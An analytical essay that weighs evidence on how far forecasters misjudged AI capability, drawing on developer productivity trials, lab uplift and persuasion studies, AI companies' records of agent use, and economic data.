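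On 136 of the 246 tasks, the developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. On the other 110, they had to work without generative AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, along with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. The tasks took two hours on average. The developers reported their own times and usually recorded their screens, so METR could check that they had followed the rules.

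Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Everyone METR asked had expected the opposite.

| | Change in time due to AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Forecast of 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast of 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Result | 19% more |

The machine-learning experts expected AI to cut a job that takes two hours without it to about 74 minutes, but the measured effect would raise the time to about 143 minutes. The experts had read a detailed description of the trial, and METR offered them more money for more accurate forecasts. The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, but they were wrong about the difference AI would make, even after using it for months.

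The developers were free to ignore AI, so it could slow them down only if they used it where it didn't help. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that it had little to add. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how they worked. Its suggestions were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of them and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. With only 16 developers, METR couldn't tell how much each cause contributed.

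Earlier experiments had given the experts some reason for optimism. In two, AI cut the time programmers needed for set exercises by 56% and 21%. But one exercise was to write a very basic web server, a task that requires no knowledge of an existing project and probably has many similar examples in the models' training data.

Time horizons gave less reason for optimism. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was only about an hour, measured by how long tasks take people new to the code. On METR's own code, newcomers needed at least five times as long as the developers. If the same was true of these projects, a job that took a developer two hours would take a newcomer ten or more, far longer than the tasks the model could usually manage. The slowdown may therefore be compatible with the test results. The experts may have mistakenly expected a tool that could help a newcomer to be equally helpful to someone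 who had worked on the code for years.

Results from companies fit this explanation. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a randomised trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm, in which AI raised productivity by 26% on average. Junior developers gained the most, while senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. Becker and colleagues caution that many studies of this kind count output, such as lines of code or the number of changes, which AI can increase without more work getting done.

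Researchers have no standard way to measure the benefit either. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures, with a single study typically using about five. It concluded that AI can support productivity but that the evidence doesn't yet support a simple answer for every setting.

METR's trial is therefore good evidence that experts can greatly overestimate how useful AI will be, but only for one kind of user. It doesn't show that people who underestimate benchmark scores also overestimate usefulness, because METR's experts were a different group from the forecasters who had underestimated the scores.

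### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. For those ten, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

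METR believes the true benefit was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

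Leaving even a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has four five-hour jobs on which AI saves no time and one 20-hour job that AI cuts to two hours. AI would reduce the total from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%. If the developer keeps the long job out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

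METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably cause "material acceleration", but in its fuller account METR calls the data only very weak evidence of how large that acceleration is. The developers' reluctance to give up AI suggests they find it valuable. But the developers in the first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, so reluctance alone is poor evidence that AI speeds developers up.

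The same problem affects surveys. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, recruited partly through its staff's contacts, how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Part of the difference may come from low-value tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick, such as building an unimportant dashboard. METR suspects that even the lower figures are too high, because the developers in its first trial overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group.

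METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program for fine-tuning an AI model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

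Since everyone had the same task, the developers couldn't keep the jobs on which AI would help most out of the study. The result suggests that better models help people more, at least on this task. But a program's running time is easy to measure and to improve by trial and error, which suits AI. Comparing two models also doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI, so we can't tell from the pilot whether the experts' forecasts from 2025 would be right today.

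### A virology test and a laboratory trial

In biology, forecasters have made errors in both directions. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed experts on what language models would be able to do and how that would affect the risk of an epidemic. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most of the 46 experts and 22 superforecasters expected this only after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

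The experts gave the test some weight. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if AI could match the top team. They therefore seem to have predicted late dates more because they doubted AI's ability than because they distrusted the test.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that summer that measured how much AI helped beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and leading AI models, including o3, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it.

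Before the results came out, a panel of 77 people forecast the share of each group that would succeed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median forecasts. The panel also included 30 biosecurity experts, whose forecasts fell between those of the two forecaster groups shown.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
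| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The panel's forecast for the AI group was 22 points too high, partly because the panel overestimated how many beginners would succeed without AI. If AI had multiplied the actual success rate without it, 6.6%, by as much as the panel expected, 15% of the AI group would have succeeded. About 12 of the 22 points therefore came from underestimating how hard the work was for beginners.

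The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, mainly for this reason. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. Hong and colleagues later combined data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core set by 1.3, close to what the virologists expected. But the range around that estimate, 0.7 to 2.35, also includes the superforecasters' figure and the whole panel's.

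So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On one of the three core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also more likely to reach each of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, except one.

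Some people in the control group may have had help from AI, which would make AI's benefit look smaller. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) warns that people in such trials may use AI outside the sessions or come across it through a search engine. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices they provided, and their conclusions didn't change when they left out the four people who admitted to using AI occasionally.

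A system can answer expert questions well and still not help a beginner much. Experts wrote the test questions and included the relevant details, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may fail to spot a wrong answer. The models made mistakes, especially on one task that required careful planning. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

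Beginners can benefit much more from AI when the task requires no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on a set of biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. The contrast suggests that much of the difficulty in the laboratory was in the practical work, though the people and tasks were different.

The two biology results support the critics' claim that rapid gains on a test may transfer weakly to real work. They don't show that the experts were right about AI's skill at troubleshooting, because a beginner can fail in the laboratory even with good advice. The experts still seem to have expected AI to gain that narrower skill years later than it did.

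The trial is also out of date. By the time Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, the longest time horizon on software tasks was about six times o3's. After seeing the results, the panel lowered its forecasts of how many people in the AI group would succeed in a repeat of the trial to 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The 2026 forecast is hardly above the 6.6% of people who succeeded without AI in 2025, so it implies that newer models would be little more useful.

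### AI against expert persuaders

AI has done better in experiments on persuasion. Research on early systems found them no more persuasive than people on average, and later work suggested that AI might match or beat ordinary people recruited online. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that tested AI against much stronger opponents.

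In these experiments the AI worked alone, and the people were its audience. The results are therefore better evidence of AI's own capability than those of a trial in which the outcome depends on how well someone uses it.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat, then rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk to an AI or a person and didn't tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

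| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they remained 4.1 points behind it.

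The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI had to write short messages at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

Speed is a real ability, and anyone who uses AI to persuade people by text can exploit it. But the format suited AI, because everyone had to type, nobody could paste in prepared text, and the participants were strangers in a paid study. The results don't show that AI would beat a good canvasser face to face or a friend the participant trusted.

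The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinion. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a British company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After the chat, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

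This result is harder to dismiss than a test score because people gave away real money, though the sums were small. It goes beyond what earlier research had suggested AI could do, but without forecasts to compare it with, it can't show how far experts underestimated AI.

Most of the effect on opinion also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the amount donated.

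## Records from AI systems in use

AI companies' own records cover more kinds of work and newer models than randomised trials do, but they have no control group, and the companies choose what to publish. People who think forecasters underestimated AI now cite these records as evidence that agents succeed at research tasks far more often than they did a few months ago, while critics cite them to show how often agents still fail.

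### Agents in OpenAI's research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's research staff used coding agents, including its own Codex. Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents in their daily work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge from the sessions whether the agent had succeeded. It sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long each would have taken a person, since nobody had timed a person doing them. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

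That last step could matter a lot. Suppose the classifier labels 35 out of 100 tasks as clear successes and 41 as clear failures, and can't judge the other 24. The published success rate would be 35 out of 76, or 46%. The true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 59%, depending on how many of the other 24 succeeded.

In November OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) updated the method and the results. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these rates of success without human help:

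| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeed more often with human help, but they frequently need it. In the six months before the September account, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Success also varied with the type of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. The average success rate therefore depends on what researchers ask agents to do, and OpenAI warned that the mix of requests may have changed between March and October.

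The September account mentions a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor training runs, which would raise the average even if the models stayed the same. But to explain the whole 23-point rise, monitoring would have had to replace hard coding work in about 43% of all tasks of two to four hours, if the 79% and 25% rates also held for tasks of that length. Better models probably account for much of the improvement, though the records can't show how much.

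OpenAI's staff also used agents far more. In mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, and by October the figure was 5.7 per researcher. These figures measure running time, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful. In interviews, researchers complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' judgement about research. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped to produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

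In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and METR's first trial found that developers can value a tool that slows them down. The answers are better evidence of how much researchers rely on agents than of how much faster they work, though so many researchers are unlikely to be mistaken about a trade that large.

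### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's figures are less impressive. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code by October, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. It credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment in the organisation. Yet The News International reports that in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

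Anthropic's figures show much faster change. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The company weights tasks by how long they would take people and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

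Claude's 26% and the 12% of code changes at Google that needed no human help measure different things, so they don't show that Claude did about twice as well. In a share of code changes, a one-line fix and a week's work are weighted equally. If a supervisor corrected the AI once during a long task, Google would count the change among the 88% that needed human help, while Anthropic could still say that Claude had led the work.

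METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) goes further than any company's own account, and estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

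The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did in the 19 months before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

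The twofold figure comes from benchmark scores, so it can't settle whether benchmark gains reflect real capability. Evidence from inside Anthropic could have provided an independent check, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up its rivals. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question either.

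The assessment surprised people who follow AI closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz also points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could see a single jump instead of faster growth. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included, so even well-informed outsiders may be forecasting from an outdated starting point.

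### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods, and AI speeds up only the second. Suppose progress used to be 1 unit a year, with half coming from each source. For progress to reach 2 units a year while computing power still contributes 0.5, better methods must contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. If methods had contributed two-thirds of the progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

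Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, and that the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. Researchers would then have to do about nine times as much work to find improvements three times as fast. Cotra gives a range of about four to nine times, then raises the estimate to around ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

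The estimated speed-up of ten depends heavily on the starting figure. When METR included other developers, it found that overall progress was only 1.4 times as fast. If that figure is right, methods that used to supply half of the progress must now improve 1.8 times as fast. Squaring 1.8 gives a speed-up of about 3.2, before any allowance for harder ideas.

The match with the staff's own estimate is also weaker evidence than it appears, because developers have overestimated AI's benefit before. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the risk they were supposed to measure. A tenfold speed-up would be very strong evidence that AI is useful in real work, but that figure comes from benchmark scores and a set of assumptions, and nobody has measured it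 directly.

### Ramez Naam's comparison

In November, the writer Ramez Naam used the OpenAI and Google records to make the critics' case. Naam compares the length of tasks that agents can complete inside the companies with the time horizons that benchmarks imply, both at 80% success. For the same models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from benchmarks predict.

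Another of Naam's ratios is even larger, at 133. It compares a reconstructed benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September with OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. Benchmarks therefore implied that AI could usually finish jobs of more than three working days, while OpenAI's records implied this only for jobs of about 12 minutes.

The success rates OpenAI published in November allow a rough check of that figure. The middle of the two-to-four-hour band is about 2.8 hours on a logarithmic scale, and the middle of the next band is twice that. Fitting METR's formula to the two success rates for each month gives these horizons:

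| Month | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| Growth | 2.6 times | 1.3 times |

The 80% horizon for October is close to the 12 minutes Naam's ratio implies, so the very low figure doesn't seem to be an arithmetic error. The 80% horizon also grew slowly, which agrees with Naam's argument. But the 50% horizon more than doubled, which would mean a doubling time of about five months. That is longer than the 3.6 months METR now finds on its own tasks but shorter than the seven months it found in 2025, which many forecasters used as their guide.

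The 50% figures are more reliable than the 80% figures because they are close to the lengths of the tasks OpenAI measured. The 80% figures assume that the formula also holds for tasks about ten times shorter. If success on the longer tasks in October had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. Naam's argument about growth may therefore depend heavily on the choice of 80%.

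### Objections to the comparison

The benchmark figure in the largest ratio, 26.7 hours, is itself an extrapolation. The reconstruction converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's hours, and nobody tested whether AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that long. METR's 80% horizon had reached three hours in April. If it then doubled every 3.6 months, it would have been about seven hours by 1 September. To reach 26.7 hours by then, it would have had to double about every six weeks.

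Seven hours is still about 35 times as long as 12 minutes. Naam gets a similar but fairer ratio, 33, by comparing the same models. The objection refutes the figure of 133, but the gap remains very large.

More of the gap may come from how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR times people who are new to the code, and in its own check they took 5 to 18 times as long as regular staff. OpenAI's estimates might be closer to how long one of its own researchers would take. If so, a 33-fold difference would shrink to between about 2-fold and 7-fold. OpenAI describes the estimate only as the time a human would take, so nobody outside the company can make this correction with confidence.

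Critics of Naam's comparison also point out that some tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is in someone else's system, or to make a wrong idea work. METR's tasks are mostly ones that people have completed. An agent might have a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on tasks that can be done. If 10% of the tasks in its daily work are impossible, it must solve 89% of the rest to succeed 80% of the time overall, so its 80% horizon falls to about 8 minutes. Its 50% horizon falls only to 51 minutes. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time, however short the tasks are, so an 80% horizon is no longer meaningful.

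People may also hand over harder tasks as models improve. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 60% to 80% on easy tasks and from 10% to 30% on hard ones. If researchers respond by cutting the share of easy tasks from 80% to 40%, the overall success rate stays at 50%. The records would show no progress, although the agent had improved by 20 percentage points on both kinds of task. OpenAI says its researchers handed over longer and higher-level tasks over the year. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

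But the choice of tasks can also bias the results upward. Researchers learn what agents are good at and stop giving them other tasks, which raises the success rate even if the models haven't improved. A company could separate this effect from improvement in the models by giving each new model the same set of old requests, but the published figures don't come from such a test.

The comparison also leaves out Anthropic, which has not published comparable data. If Anthropic's agents are well ahead of the others, Naam's ratios understate the best AI systems in use. METR's assessment is consistent with this, and Naam reasonably complains that Anthropic withheld the evidence that could show it. But Google and OpenAI are also leading developers, and a lead of a few months would close only a small part of a 33-fold gap, which would take about 18 months to close at one doubling every 3.6 months.

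Naam is therefore probably right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of task people can hand to an agent and expect to get back finished. It is uncertain how much of this comes from weak agents and how much from impossible requests and different ways of measuring time. The argument about growth is weaker, because OpenAI's agents improved quickly by the measure closest to the data. The people most surprised by benchmark scores were wrong about the pace of improvement.

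### Growth and jobs

Outside the AI companies, the effects are harder to see. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, and that the accompanying stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. Much of the spending on data centres goes on imports, which don't add to GDP.

Neither effect depends on what AI can do. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the models later run there prove useless, and share prices reflect what investors expect. Productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work, would be a better measure. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

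Critics can't conclude much from that, because current levels of use should produce only small gains. AI assisted 5.7% of work at the end of 2025. If it cut the time for that work by a fifth, which would be a large benefit, it would save only about 1.1% of all working time. The saving would not raise output if people spent the time on breaks or unimportant work. An effect of that size is easy to miss in a year when interest rates, trade and energy prices are also changing.

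Studies of employment give mixed results. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The French central bank's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

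If AI is taking over junior work, it must be able to do at least some of it, so the American and French results are evidence of capability. The evidence is only mild because employers can stop hiring juniors for other reasons, including what they expect AI to do next year. The Canadian result suggests that something besides AI is making it harder for young people to find work.

The absence of mass unemployment doesn't help the critics much either. A company can use AI to produce more with the same staff, or keep people on to check the AI's work. That work can need a lot of checking. OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others that day, according to the Rundown AI. An employer who used AI for contracts or tax returns would need people to catch such errors before the work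 reached customers.

### Why adoption lags behind capability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) why a capable technology can take decades to change the economy. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of products that use them, individuals' decisions to adopt those products, and the slower spread of a technology as organisations and laws change around it. Each happens at its own speed. A new model can double a test score in a month, but a hospital needs longer to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes.

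The main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories, laying out machines to suit the flow of work and training workers to run them. The motors already worked well, so anyone who judged them by the output of the first electric factories would have underestimated them.

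For the same reason, AI's small economic effect doesn't show that its capability is low. OpenAI's records show that adoption can be uneven even where nobody has to wait for a product or a law. Its research staff increased their use of coding agents faster than its other teams did. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. They worked for the same company and probably had access to much the same models, so differences in AI capability are unlikely to explain this almost tenfold gap. It must come partly from their jobs and partly from their habits. Fortune (2026), writing about OpenAI's September figures, reported that a few users were comfortable with many agents while most used them "more sparingly and hesitantly".

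Slow adoption could be used to excuse any disappointing result. This explanation is weakest inside AI companies, where the staff are keen, the tools are cheap for them to use and managers want the tools to succeed. When agents working there without help still fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, slow adoption can't be the reason. These records are therefore better evidence of the limits of AI than GDP figures are, even though GDP covers much more activity.

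Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction also weakens the inference from high revenue to high capability. If adoption lags capability, companies are still discovering uses for models that have existed for a year or more. If 2% of firms pay for a model one year and 10% pay for the same model two years later, each spending the same amount, its maker's revenue grows fivefold although the model has not improved. Revenue that beats a forecast may therefore reflect faster adoption than expected rather than faster progress in capability.

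Combined revenue growth can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year partway through 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. If one company earned $10 billion and grew 3.5-fold a year, and another earned $1 billion and grew tenfold a year, their combined revenue would grow 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

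Todd treats revenue as a sign of AI's value, and argues that prices are more likely to understate that value than exaggerate it, because free models force companies to compete. This is a fair point, and it makes it hard to believe that AI is useless outside tests. But forecasters who expected AI to be useful and customers to adopt it slowly could have underestimated revenue by just as much.
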